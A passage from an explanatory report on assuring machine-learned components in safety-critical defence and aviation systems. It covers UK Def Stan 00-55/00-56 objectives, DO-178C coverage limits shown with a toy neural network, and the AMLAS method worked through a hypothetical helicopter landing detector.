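- have independent people examine the development work more closely
- depend less on the critical component, for example by adding a different kind of backup

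For the truck, a higher assurance level would mostly add activities designed for written code. More testing would help if it covered new conditions, and an independent reviewer might notice that nobody had collected any images in snow.

The backup looks the most promising. The Ministry advises designers to put the highest integrity requirements on simple parts and avoid relying on complex ones. A laser scanner with conventional software could stop the truck whenever anything was in its path, whether or not the learned component had recognised a person. But the supplier would need evidence that the scanner and the learned component fail independently, and heavy rain might affect both.

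### The six objectives

Whichever standard it uses, the supplier has to meet six objectives in 00-55, which the UK Ministry of Defence lists in its code of practice. In plainer words, and with the truck as the example, they are:

1. **Define safety requirements that manage the software's part in system hazards.** The supplier has to work out how far away the detector must find a person for the truck to stop in time. This depends on the speed, the brakes and the load as well as the software.
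2. **Preserve the intent of the requirements when breaking them down.** "Detect people" might become separate requirements for people who are standing, crouching or partly hidden. If nobody writes one for people lying on the ground, part of the original intent has gone.
3. **Demonstrate that the software satisfies the requirements.** For the detector, most of this evidence would come from tests.
4. **Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour, including in how the software generates and uses data.** This goes beyond the stated requirements. A detector that never misses anybody might still mistake shadows for people and brake hard in front of a following vehicle.
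5. **Establish confidence in proportion to the software's contribution to risk.** A truck that shares a road with pedestrians needs stronger evidence than one that works inside a fence. Assurance levels are the usual way to grade this.
6. **Address the safety consequences of adaptive behaviour.** This would matter most if the truck retrained itself every night on the day's images, since the supplier would have to show that no update made it worse at finding people.

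The sixth principle is a later addition. DE&S's leaflet *Safety Management Guidance for Software Only Projects* (2014) lists only five, taken from the 00-56 of the time. None concerns adaptive behaviour, and the fourth does not mention data. The Ministry had added both subjects by the 2021 issue of 00-55. Neither addition is specific to machine learning, but both matter more when software learns from data.

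None of the six objectives mentions code, so a learned component can in principle meet them all. But the objectives don't specify how much evidence is enough. The fifth requires only that the evidence be proportionate, as Issue 4 of 00-56 did, and the truck's supplier has no established levels for grading its evidence.

The 2014 leaflet also has a questionnaire for deciding whether software is safety-related. One of the eight questions is whether a hazard could arise because the system or its operator received corrupt but credible data. Learned components often fail this way, because a wrong label looks like a right one. A component that only advises people could therefore be safety-related if they act on its advice.

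### What the machine learning notes allow

In 00-56, the Ministry of Defence makes explicit allowance for learned software mainly in the requirements on tracing. Under a note to clause 9.3, a supplier that cannot trace requirements into the implementation has to preserve the intent of each broken-down requirement and describe its approach in the safety management plan. Under a similar note to clause 9.4, the supplier's alternative arguments have to keep the hazard log valid.

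The hazard log records which hazards are under control. For hand-written software, an entry might record that a particular routine limits the truck's speed, and a reviewer could read that routine. The detector has no such routine to read, but the supplier could trace each requirement to data instead. The requirement to detect crouching people, for example, could be linked to a set of training images that show them, a separate set of test images, and the result on that test set. A reviewer could then follow the chain from the hazard to the test result without interpreting any parameters.

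Such a chain is weaker than a trace into code. A reviewer can read the speed-limiting routine and see what it will do at any speed. A good result on 2,000 images of crouching people shows what the detector did with those images, but the supplier still has to argue that it will do as well with others. The Ministry doesn't say in either note what a sufficient argument would contain, so it and the supplier have to settle that for each project.

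The relaxation in the notes is also limited, because Clause 9.4 separately requires evidence that the whole set of safety requirements is complete and consistent, and that each requirement is correct and unambiguous. The clause makes no matching allowance for machine learning, although it is open to tailoring. The truck's supplier would have to decide whether a pair of boots visible under a parked lorry counts as a person, and then show that it had considered every other case that matters, which may be harder than the tracing.

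Other notes cover record-keeping and uncertain outputs. The supplier has to keep enough information for others to review and repeat its safety analysis. For a learned component, this presumably includes the training images, their labels and the settings used in training. The Ministry warns that large, fast-changing data sets will be hard to keep accessible and wants suppliers to plan for this early. It also expects that artificial intelligence may pass probabilities to other systems instead of definite answers. If the detector reports a 30 per cent chance that a shape is a person, somebody has to decide whether the truck should brake. The Ministry says that such uncertain data makes the command summary more important.

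### The safety case and the search for counter-evidence

Clause 10.2 still requires the "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that Issue 4 required in 2007. The supplier must show that its arguments and evidence are sound, comprehensive and trustworthy, and provide objective evidence where practicable. It must also justify its methods and explain how it will deal with any safety requirement it has not fully met.

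The evidence has to be diverse so that an error in one item does not undermine the whole argument. Another 10,000 photographs from the same base would give the truck's supplier more evidence but little more diversity. If it never snows at the base, none of them will reveal a problem with snow. Trials with dummies at night, a simulation of bad weather and a second team's check of the labels could also be wrong, but probably for different reasons.

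00-56 also requires engineering work that can detect counter-evidence, which is a stronger duty than reporting bad results that happen to turn up. The supplier has to choose the most effective methods for showing that it has met each requirement, or for finding evidence that it has not, and put them in its plan. The Ministry normally prefers tests to analysis for showing that a requirement has been met.

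A test can satisfy the wording of these clauses and still be nearly useless. If engineers set aside a tenth of their images for testing and train on the rest, both sets have the same gaps. A serious search for counter-evidence would focus on the people the detector is most likely to miss. On a military base, these include soldiers in camouflage, whom a detector trained on ordinary street scenes might miss. The Ministry can hire a third party to do this work, and there is a good case for doing so with learned software, because a supplier has little commercial reason to look hard for its own product's failures.

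A project can continue with incomplete evidence, but the supplier's safety case report has to explain why the system can operate despite any gap and how to reduce the remaining risk. If the supplier has no good explanation, it should tell the Ministry, so that the accountable person and the safety committee can help address the gap. For example, they might restrict the truck to daylight or to roads closed to pedestrians. This flexibility is useful, but it means the standards set no fixed point at which weak evidence must lead to a refusal.

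### Evaluation, delivery and service

For weapons and munitions, the UK Ministry of Defence lists the documents needed for the independent technical evaluation. They include a safety management plan for the software, an analysis of what happens if each function fails, and a report that justifies the chosen level of design integrity. The software safety summary identifies the programmable elements, explains how they fit together and which standards the supplier followed, and summarises the claims, arguments and evidence. Evaluators should be able to inspect any lower-level evidence the summary cites.

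Evaluators check this material against both 00-55 and the agreed open standard, then report any shortfalls and recommend further action. They can also review evidence during development, which would be especially useful for a learned component because a gap in the training data is much easier to fill before the model is finished. An evaluator who arrives just before delivery may have to recommend collecting new images, retraining the model and repeating the tests.

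If the contract includes support in service, the supplier has to collect safety data and review the safety case wherever experience differs from the assumptions in it. The Ministry of Defence says that systems with learned components may produce a lot of data, and that an incident may not be obvious when a system works remotely. If the truck passes close to somebody it failed to detect, there may be no driver to report it. The Ministry therefore calls automated logging and analysis vital in such cases. The log would need another source of information, such as a second sensor, because the detector can't record a person it missed.

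In 00-55, the Ministry of Defence allows for assumptions that nobody can confirm before delivery. The supplier has to document them, and somebody may have to monitor whether they hold once the system is in use. This makes it easier to accept a learned component while some questions about it remain open, but part of the evidence then comes from exposing people to the system.

### Does the supplier need a rigorous process or a good result?

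The Ministry of Defence does not impose an integrity scheme in 00-56 because it wants suppliers to use civil and other open standards as far as possible. Formally, suppliers can argue from whatever evidence they have, but most of those standards for software have integrity schemes of their own. The code of practice goes further by treating a rigorous process as the only viable defence against bugs and having evaluators check that rigour. A supplier that relied mainly on test results could comply with 00-56 and still have trouble with an evaluator who followed the code.

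The conflict is smaller if "bugs" has its usual meaning. The code of practice covers errors in requirements and in program code. When the truck's detector misses a crouching soldier, every line of its program may have run as the programmers intended. A rigorous process is still the right way to develop the braking software, but the code of practice offers no comparable method for preventing such a miss. It seems reasonable to extend that rigour to how engineers collect, label and check the data, but there is much less experience to show which of these activities prevent which failures.

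The Ministry also uses "design integrity" in two senses. It can mean the rigour of the development process or, as defined at the back of 00-56, the extent to which a design is free from flaws that could cause hazards. For hand-written software, rigour is a fairly safe sign that few flaws remain. But a team could train the truck's detector with great care and still deliver one that misses one person in fifty, because some errors are normal for a machine-learned component.

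When a supplier gives part of a system an explicit safety function, clause 9.5 requires the supplier to specify either a minimum design integrity or a probability of failure. The truck's supplier could choose the probability and try to measure it by counting how often the detector misses people in tests. This would be more direct than inferring safety from the care taken in development, but the supplier would need enough tests, in conditions close enough to those on a real base, to support the number.

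## Why assurance-level schemes do not fit learned software

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, is one of the open standards that 00-55 allows a supplier to adopt. American and European committees finished it in 2011 and kept most of the text of its predecessor, DO-178B. Researchers have applied its objectives one by one to neural networks, which makes it a useful test of how well assurance levels work for learned software.

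### What each level requires

DO-178C has five levels, based on the worst effect a software failure could have. Each level has objectives, which are results the developer must demonstrate. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
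| B | Serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that struggles to fly the aircraft | 69 | 18 |
| C | Much smaller safety margins or a much higher workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Slight inconvenience or extra work | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The largest increase in objectives is from level D to level C, which adds 36. Many of these concern the detailed design and the code, and are hard for learned software to meet.

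Suppose an uncrewed aircraft must stop for people in its path as it taxis across an airfield. The developer uses this system requirement to derive a high-level requirement for the software, such as commanding the brakes when an object ahead is the size of a person. A low-level requirement is detailed enough to turn directly into code. Here it might be to brake if the object is more than 0.9 metres high or wide, since a person lying down is wide but not tall. A programmer then writes the rule as a line of code. The developer has to record the links so that every requirement can be traced to code and every line of code can be traced back to a requirement.

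Next, the developer writes tests from the requirements and measures how much of the code they exercise (structural coverage). At Level C, the tests must run every statement. One test with a standing person, 1.8 metres high and 0.5 wide, is enough to run the braking rule. At Level B, every decision must also come out both true and false, so the developer adds a test with a traffic cone, for which the aircraft should not brake. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself (modified condition/decision coverage). The first two tests don't show this for width, so the developer adds a third with a person lying down.

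Measuring coverage has therefore revealed an untested behaviour. In a real project, such a gap may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code does something nobody asked for.

### A network with nine parameters

Now suppose that the developer trains a very small neural network to do the same job. It has two hidden units, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and one output, *y*:

*h*₁ = max(0, 1 × height + 0 × width − 0.8)

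*h*₂ = max(0, 0 × height + 1 × width − 0.8)

*y* = 1 × *h*₁ + 1 × *h*₂ − 0.1

The aircraft brakes if *y* is above zero. The nine fixed numbers in these equations are the parameters. Training would not produce such tidy values, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. The last column of the table below gives the output after changing one parameter, the weight on *h*₂ in the third equation, from 1 to 0.

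| Object | Height | Width | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* | *y* after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing person | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Traffic cone | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Person lying down | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The program that runs the network is a short loop. For each unit, it multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. With the standing person, the first unit's total is positive and the second's is negative, so this test runs every line of the loop and takes both branches of its one decision. The cone is needed only to test the other outcome of the final comparison, where *y* is not above zero. Each decision contains one condition, so these two tests give full coverage even by the Level A measure.

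After the change to the weight, the program is the same, both tests still pass and coverage is still complete, but the aircraft would run over a person lying on the taxiway. With the written rule, the developer had to test that case to meet the Level A measure. In the network, the rule about width is in a parameter, and structural coverage doesn't measure parameters. A test for people lying down would have caught the error, but somebody would have had to think of it, and coverage is supposed to help find the cases nobody has thought of.

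Larger networks have many more parameters but run much the same loop of code. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites an experiment in which one randomly chosen input covered all of a network's code. It concludes that a developer can meet the coverage objectives, but that this reveals little about what the network does.

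DO-178C has a category for data that changes how a program behaves, such as a configuration table. The developer has to verify all the behaviour that results from the data. This would be possible for nine parameters, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large network.

We can prove some things about how a small network behaves from its parameters. In the original toy network, *h*₁ is never negative and *h*₂ is at least width − 0.8, so *y* is at least width − 0.9. The aircraft will therefore brake for every object wider than 0.9 metres. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a report by aircraft manufacturers, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA, describes software that produces such proofs automatically. One program, Reluplex, had worked on collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden units. Later programs were hundreds of times faster,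 but nobody had yet demonstrated them on real systems.

Even with faster proofs, it would still be difficult to verify software that recognises people in camera images. A proof needs a precisely stated condition, such as "wider than 0.9 metres", and there is no such condition for the pixels that show a person.

### How far the levels stretch

Nobody can trace the parameters of such a detector to a requirement either. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) adds that training may introduce behaviour that the usual checks would neither prevent nor detect.

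Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to fit a fixed model into DO-178C. They treat training as part of the design of the wider system and give the finished network to the software team as its low-level requirements. Programmers can then write code that performs the network's arithmetic and trace the code to the network, but nobody can trace the network to the requirements above it. This doesn't matter at Level D, where the standard has no objectives for low-level requirements. A learned component can meet every Level D objective, as their analysis shows, but largely because that level omits the checks the component would fail.

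For Level C, the same group added a second network. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that reads airport signs through a camera and could warn the crew, or apply the brakes, if an aircraft was about to cross a holding position without permission. The two networks have different designs, and different people developed them in different programming languages. One learned from images made with the FlightGear flight simulator and the other from images made with X-Plane. A conventional program compares their answers and suppresses the output if they name different signs or place the sign in clearly different parts of the image. The team argues that, under established aviation practice, each network then needs only Level D, although the system is at Level C.

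The argument depends on the two networks making different mistakes. Both could misread the same dirty or half-hidden sign, and the wrong answer would then pass the comparison. The images came from simulators, and the team set the agreement threshold to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time, which measures usefulness rather than safety. AVSI warned that aviation's redundancy rules were mainly meant for hardware failures and may need to change for machine learning.

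Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, might not accept the lower level for each network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that EASA does not allow a lower level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. EASA also planned to exclude learned components from Levels A and B at first. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) finds that researchers have made learned software compatible with conventional assurance up to Level C for selected uses, but that standard methods are insufficient above that level.

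### The entries in IEC 61508 and EN 50716

Some assurance-level schemes mention artificial intelligence. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which 00-55 adopts, includes "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of techniques for designing the structure of software. The table has no recommendation for or against it at safety integrity level 1, and lists it as not recommended at levels 2 to 4.

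The row covers only programs that diagnose and correct faults while a system is running. A network that detects people in images doesn't do this, although a cautious assessor might still apply the row to it. Suppliers can still use a technique rated "not recommended" if they justify the choice and the assessor agrees.

The European railway standard, EN 50716, has a broader row for artificial intelligence and machine learning. The entry for Basic Integrity, the grade below the four safety integrity levels, is a dash, meaning no recommendation either way. In April 2026 the standards body CENELEC circulated a draft amendment, *Railway Applications*, that would leave the technical requirements unchanged. The committee thought it was too early for less restrictive provisions because mature standards for checking machine learning in safety-critical systems do not yet exist.

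Much of the amendment covers AI used as a tool, for example to draft tests or documents, and it would clarify that the table doesn't apply directly to such tools. For learned software that runs on a train, it describes problems that engineers can't yet be confident of solving, including making the training data complete enough, checking a program whose structure nobody can analyse, and confirming that it has learned the right function. *Railway Applications* also separates the trained result from the software around it. Programmers would still have to develop the model's code and the training algorithm to the relevant integrity level, and add further measures for the training process and its result.

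### Other ways to comply

These schemes do not in themselves rule out approval of learned software. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) calls DO-178C "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting the regulations. An applicant may use another method if it meets the requirements, ensures an equivalent level of software safety, and has EASA's approval for that product. Vidot and colleagues expect that the regulations can stay as they are for models that finish learning before they enter service. They think the gap is in the standards used to demonstrate compliance.

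In the United States, Collins Aerospace has already agreed such a method with the FAA. Its product recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, explain that the company chose a Level D function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence a network needs at little risk to flights. Collins described the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then accepted a means of compliance based on this evidence, which sets a precedent, but only for advice that a pilot can ignore.

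Civil bodies are also writing objectives specifically for learned software. EASA (2026) published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a proposed third issue of its guidance in June 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September the agency was moving towards requirements for particular fields of aviation. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) lists the joint international standard as a draft, with publication planned for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026.

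SAE International's gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, explains why existing standards could not be relied on for AI, and the committee behind the joint standard started from it. The draft adds a stage between system design and software development, in which developers set requirements for the data, train the model and verify it. Programmers then implement the model under DO-178C as usual. The first issue covers only fixed models trained on labelled examples, and only where the hazard analysis assigns Level C or lower.

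Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a more basic reservation from the FAA, which thinks the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants evidence about the model, such as its expected error, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs. The toy network's coverage figures provide none of this, and measuring its response to small input changes would be a reasonable way to look for problems in its parameters.

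### Do the levels predict safety?

An applicant who proposes another method has to show that it is as safe as DO-178C, but nobody knows how often software developed to a given level fails. According to AVSI, aircraft safety assessments treat the contribution of software qualitatively and give no figure for its reliability. The assessments rest on the assumption that a design error is sufficiently unlikely to contribute to a hazard if the developer has done the work for the assigned level.

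The best-known British evidence against the levels comes from the C-130J Hercules transport aircraft. Analysts examined its software for the Ministry of Defence, using static analysis, after it had been through DO-178B. Andy German reported in 2003 that they still found anomalies and saw no clear difference between Level A and Level B software. If so, the extra work at Level A may have done less to improve the software than its cost suggests. But most of the anomalies had no effect on safety, and a count of anomalies doesn't measure how often software fails. Level A software might also have been worse without the extra work.

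Defenders of the levels point to experience. AVSI considers existing techniques very effective at limiting design errors in conventional software, so it thinks doing without a number is arguably justified. *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012) likewise reports that DO-178B had struck a good balance between effort and confidence, so its successor was meant to improve the text "without raising the bar".

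AVSI accepts that this defence does not extend to learned software. It considers current guidance necessary but not sufficient for machine learning, and finds no available technique that gives equivalent confidence.

In 2013, Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid compared prescriptive certification with an argued assurance case by applying both to aircraft wheel-brake software. They concluded that both approaches are useful, and that even when a developer follows a prescriptive standard, an explicit argument helps to explain why the evidence supports the claim that the software is safe.

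Full coverage is reassuring for written code because a dangerous rule would usually occupy some part of the code, and the tests would have to reach it. DO-178C does not require the developer to write this reasoning down for each product, so a team could meet the coverage objective for a network without noticing that the reasoning no longer applied. The team would be much less likely to miss the weakness if it had to argue that two tests were enough for the toy network.

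AVSI noted in 2020, however, that industry still had no accepted and credible way to justify how much confidence an explicit argument deserves. An assurance level at least gives the developer and the assessor a common list to work from.

The Ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, sponsored research into whether other evidence could replace some of that list. In the 2020 doctoral thesis *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness*, Standish considered many kinds of evidence for airborne software, including testing, staff competence, code structure and a product's service record. The concern was that accepting only evidence about the development process would unnecessarily rule out some technical solutions.

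Standish built a tool to help decision-makers choose a combination of evidence. Experts first judge the characteristics of each item and how it relates to the others. The tool records these judgements with fuzzy logic, which allows a statement such as "this evidence is strong" to be partly true. It then uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly recombines the best solutions found so far, to look for sets of evidence that give enough confidence for the least time and money.

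Standish applied the tool to several defence case studies and concluded that diverse evidence can achieve compliance equivalent to that of a full process-based approach. This is encouraging for older products with incomplete development records, such as the displays in the Chinook Mk3. But equivalent compliance does not establish equivalent safety, because the failure rate of the process-based approach is unknown and the result depends on the experts' judgements about each item.

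Those judgements would be harder for a learned component. Assessors could learn almost nothing about the parameters from the structure of the code, and a new model would have no service record. The argument would therefore depend much more on the data and the tests, including whether errors in one could affect the other.

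## Building a safety argument for a learned component

A supplier that cannot rely on an assurance level has to write its own safety argument for the learned component. Researchers at the University of York began working out what such an argument needs while the Ministry of Defence still prescribed software methods. Their most complete answer is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method Paterson and colleagues describe.

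### Early work at York

In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), Kurd and Kelly observed that industry mostly limited neural networks to giving advice, because nobody had made a convincing case for trusting them with more. They proposed four criteria: a network has to compute the intended function or a safe part of it, behave predictably and repeatably, tolerate faulty inputs, and avoid hazardous outputs. They took the idea of a software safety case, with arguments from both analysis and testing, from 00-55, which was still the software standard, and did not use 00-56.

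In 2003, Kurd and Kelly thought that tests alone would not be enough, and wanted suppliers to analyse what a network's individual units and weights did. *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005) described a network designed for this analysis, which represented its knowledge as fuzzy rules. The networks that recognise objects in images are much larger and engineers can't read them this way, so AMLAS relies more on data and tests.

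By 2007, 00-56 also covered software. In *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software*, Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues (2007) focused on the British defence standards because these allowed "non-standard" arguments. They examined flight control that adapts, for example to keep a drone flying with a damaged wing. They recognised that meeting DO-178B would provide no evidence of what a network had learned.

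Alexander and colleagues suggested arguing either that the adaptive controller is at least as safe as a conventional one, or that its risk is ALARP. For the comparison, engineers would run the two controllers side by side in ordinary flight, then simulate damage that only the adaptive one could handle. The report also mentions a proposed fuel gauge whose developers would control its training statistically to bound its error. Such a bound is easier to state for a fuel gauge than for software that recognises people, because the true fuel level can be measured. The team called its outline arguments tentative because it had found no existing safety case for adaptive flight control.

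The York researchers Alexander, Herbert and Kelly wrote in *Structuring Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (2008) that 00-56 required a safety case before anyone could certify an autonomous system, but that there was no guidance on how to structure one. They therefore expected 00-56 to allow an unusual argument, but expected to have to design it themselves.

### Writing the argument down

Long arguments are hard to follow in prose, so engineers often draw them as diagrams. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) calls Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) the most commonly used notation. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines it. A GSN diagram starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until each is small enough for evidence to support it directly. Other symbols show the strategy for dividing a claim, the context in which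 it holds, and any assumptions or justifications.

Consider a hypothetical uncrewed helicopter that carries stores to troops in the field. All the figures for it here are invented. It hovers 30 metres above a landing area for five seconds while a camera takes ten pictures. A neural network, trained beforehand and then fixed, labels each picture "clear" or "not clear" of people. Conventional software lets the helicopter descend only if all ten are "clear". In words instead of symbols, the top of the argument for the network might be:

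- **Claim:** The detector meets its safety requirements at the landing sites where the forces will use it.
  - **Context:** Descriptions of the helicopter, the detector and the landing sites, and the list of requirements.
  - **Assumption:** The hazard analysis has given the detector the right requirements.
  - **Strategy:** Argue first about how engineers developed the detector, then about how they installed it.
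    - **Claim:** The trained model meets its requirements on pictures its developers have never seen.
      - **Evidence:** Results from an independent test team.
    - **Claim:** The model still meets them on the helicopter's own computer.
      - **Evidence:** Results of repeating the tests on that computer.

This layout helps a sceptical reader find the weak step in the argument. Perfect test results, for example, are not evidence for the assumption about the hazard analysis.

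For each of its stages, AMLAS provides a GSN pattern, which is a ready-made argument with blanks for the product's details. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't apply can be dangerous. A supplier can fill every blank without having good evidence for any of the claims.

Some engineers prefer a notation called Claims, Arguments, and Evidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues use it in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), and they want safety cases to put more emphasis on reasoning and evidence. For the helicopter, that would mean explaining why good results at six test sites justify a claim about a seventh.

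### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS runs alongside development, so the supplier gathers evidence while there is still time to change the model. Each stage produces part of the safety argument.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its share of the system's requirements in the stated environment |
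| Safety requirements | The component's requirements; system and environment descriptions | Requirements for the model; results of checking them | The model's requirements are a valid translation of the component's |
| Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; a log; results of checking the data | The data are good enough for developing and checking the model |
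| Learning | The model's requirements; development data and internal test data | The model; a development log; internal test results | The development approach was sufficient, and the model passes the internal tests |
| Verification | The model; its requirements; separate verification data | Verification results; a justification of the data | The model meets its requirements on inputs that played no part in development |
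| Deployment | The model; system and environment descriptions; the specification of the computer that will run it | A log of assumptions; a report on the computer; an integration test plan and results | The component still meets its requirements inside the real system |

Engineers often have to return to an earlier stage. If verification shows that the helicopter's detector fails in dust, they may need to tighten the requirements, collect more pictures and train again.

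### Scoping

The requirements at this stage don't depend on machine learning and would be the same for a human observer. Suppose the safety team will accept at most one descent towards a person per 100,000 landings, and expects someone to be in the landing area on one approach in 100. The system may then miss the person on at most one in 1,000 approaches when someone is there.

The helicopter descends towards a person only if the model misses them in all ten pictures. If its errors were independent, it could miss the person in half of all pictures and still meet the target, because the chance of missing all ten would be 1 in 1,024. But a soldier lying still in camouflage looks almost the same in every picture, so a model that misses the first will probably miss the rest. If the errors always occur together, the model must miss a person in no more than one picture in 1,000 to meet the target.

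The requirement could therefore be anything from 50 to 99.9 per cent detection, depending on an assumption about how the errors are related, which nobody can test until the model exists. The cautious choice is 99.9 per cent, which is enough whatever the relationship. Paterson and colleagues similarly start from an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and derive the requirement that their road sign detector must detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames.

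False alarms need their own limit, as they do for the road sign detector. The helicopter abandons a landing after a single "not clear", so a false alarm in 1 per cent of pictures could make it abandon up to one landing in ten. Abandoning a landing could be dangerous if the helicopter is short of fuel or under fire.

Scoping fails if the description of the environment is wrong. Suppose the forces start using the helicopter to collect casualties. There would be people in the landing area on almost every approach, so the detector must miss somebody on no more than one approach in 100,000. The unchanged detector would miss people about 100 times too often.

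Researchers who applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis, found scoping and requirements a significant challenge. According to Paterson and colleagues, clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work together to define which treatments would be unsafe and how the model could contribute to them.

### Safety requirements for the model

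Engineers next translate the component's requirements into terms they can measure on a model. They need at least one requirement for performance and one for robustness, which means performing well on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. For the helicopter, these might be:

- **Performance:** In pictures taken 25 to 35 metres above the ground, the model shall label at least 99.9 per cent of those with a person within 10 metres of the touchdown point "not clear". It shall give the same label to no more than 0.5 per cent of pictures of empty areas.
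- **Robustness:** The model shall meet the performance requirement in every possible combination of three levels of light, four ground surfaces, three levels of dust, three postures, plain or camouflaged clothing, and people in full view or half hidden.

Part of the translation is from metres to pixels. If a picture 640 pixels wide covers 40 metres of ground, each metre takes up 16 pixels. From above, a standing person is about 8 pixels by 5, and a person lying down is about 29 by 8. A person standing in the open may therefore be harder to see than one lying down. If the supplier shrinks the pictures further to save computing time, the requirement may become impossible to meet.

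Paterson and colleagues suggest two ways to check the translation. Experts can review it, or engineers can simulate a system whose model only just meets its requirements and see whether the system is safe. In a simulation of the helicopter, the result would depend on whether the engineers scattered the permitted errors at random or concentrated them on the same few people.

Another weakness is that an average can hide failures in a small group of cases. For road signs, the example in AMLAS is a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a score that combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are right and how accurately it locates them. AMLAS notes that a single threshold is rarely enough for safety, and that the supplier would have to show that this one satisfies all the original requirements. The helicopter's model could detect people in 99.9 per cent of pictures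 overall and still miss every casualty under a blanket, if few enough pictures showed one. The robustness requirement prevents this only for the conditions it lists, which don't include blankets.

### Data

The robustness list allows up to 432 combinations (3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2). The supplier could use them to write a requirement for data coverage:

- **Data coverage:** The development data shall include at least 50 pictures, from at least five sites, of each combination that can occur in service.

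That could mean 21,600 pictures. Adding three levels of rain raises the total to 64,800. Paterson and colleagues' list for road signs covers weather, light, damage and obstructions, and allows 1,728 combinations. They accept that complete coverage is hard to achieve in open environments.

Besides completeness, they expect the data to have relevance, accuracy and balance. Relevance means that the pictures resemble what the system will meet, so street-level photographs of pedestrians would be a poor choice for the helicopter. Accuracy includes correct labels. Balance means having enough examples of each class, which is difficult when the dangerous cases are rare.

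The supplier keeps three sets of data. Developers train the model on one, compare candidate models on another, and never see the verification data.

*Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (2019), by Banks and Ashmore of Dstl, treats training data as an abstract form of low-level requirements. From the checks that DO-178C requires on low-level requirements, it derives nine areas in which a supplier needs confidence in its data. Several overlap with the four in AMLAS, but the nine also include self-consistency and whether the data cover failures.

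Banks and Ashmore illustrate these with a fictional drone that has to sense when it has landed. After a very smooth landing in wet conditions, its sensors might give almost the same readings as in flight, so similar readings would have different labels. No amount of training can resolve that, and the designers may have to add a sensor. For failures, they thought it reasonable to include cases in which one of the four inputs was wrong, such as a height of 100 feet when the other three indicated a landing, but not cases in which three failed at once.

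Synthetic data can fill gaps that would be expensive or dangerous to fill with real flights. But a tool that generates new examples from a small, unrepresentative set can amplify that set's bias. The helicopter's supplier might meet its coverage requirement by adding computer-generated dust to thousands of clear pictures, even though the result looks nothing like the dust beneath a rotor.

### Learning

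Developers make many choices while training a model, including its structure and when to stop, and record their reasons in a log. They may also start from an existing network to save time. Paterson and colleagues imagine starting from one used in an autonomous truck, on the grounds that the car will encounter similar scenes. The helicopter's supplier would find this choice harder to justify, since the truck's network was trained only on side views of people.

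Training involves chance, so repeated runs produce different models. Suppose two of them meet the helicopter's requirements on the internal test data. One misses people in 2 of every 10,000 occupied pictures and raises false alarms in 40 of every 10,000 empty ones. The other misses people in 6 and raises false alarms in 15. The developers have to decide which error matters more and explain why.

A log can show that the developers made sensible choices, but it is weak evidence that the model is safe. The internal test results are also likely to overstate the chosen model's performance. If developers compare 40 candidates on the same pictures, the winner may have scored highest partly by luck.

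### Verification

Independent testers then try the model on data that its developers have not seen. Paterson and colleagues want these data to over-represent difficult but realistic cases, and recommend collecting them with "an adversarial mindset".

Independent testing can reveal mistakes in the developers' own tests. Suppose that whenever the developers photographed people for the helicopter, their lorry was parked at the edge of the landing area. The model might learn to recognise the lorry instead of the people. It would then do well on the internal test data, which came from the same sessions, but fail on another team's photographs of people without a lorry.

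Testers can also prove some properties mathematically. In the road sign example, a tool called DeepCert adds simulated fog to each picture and finds the level below which the model's answer cannot change. Testers could use the same method with dust for the helicopter. If the model met its requirement up to a dust level of 0.5, and flight trials never produced more than 0.3, the supplier could claim a margin.

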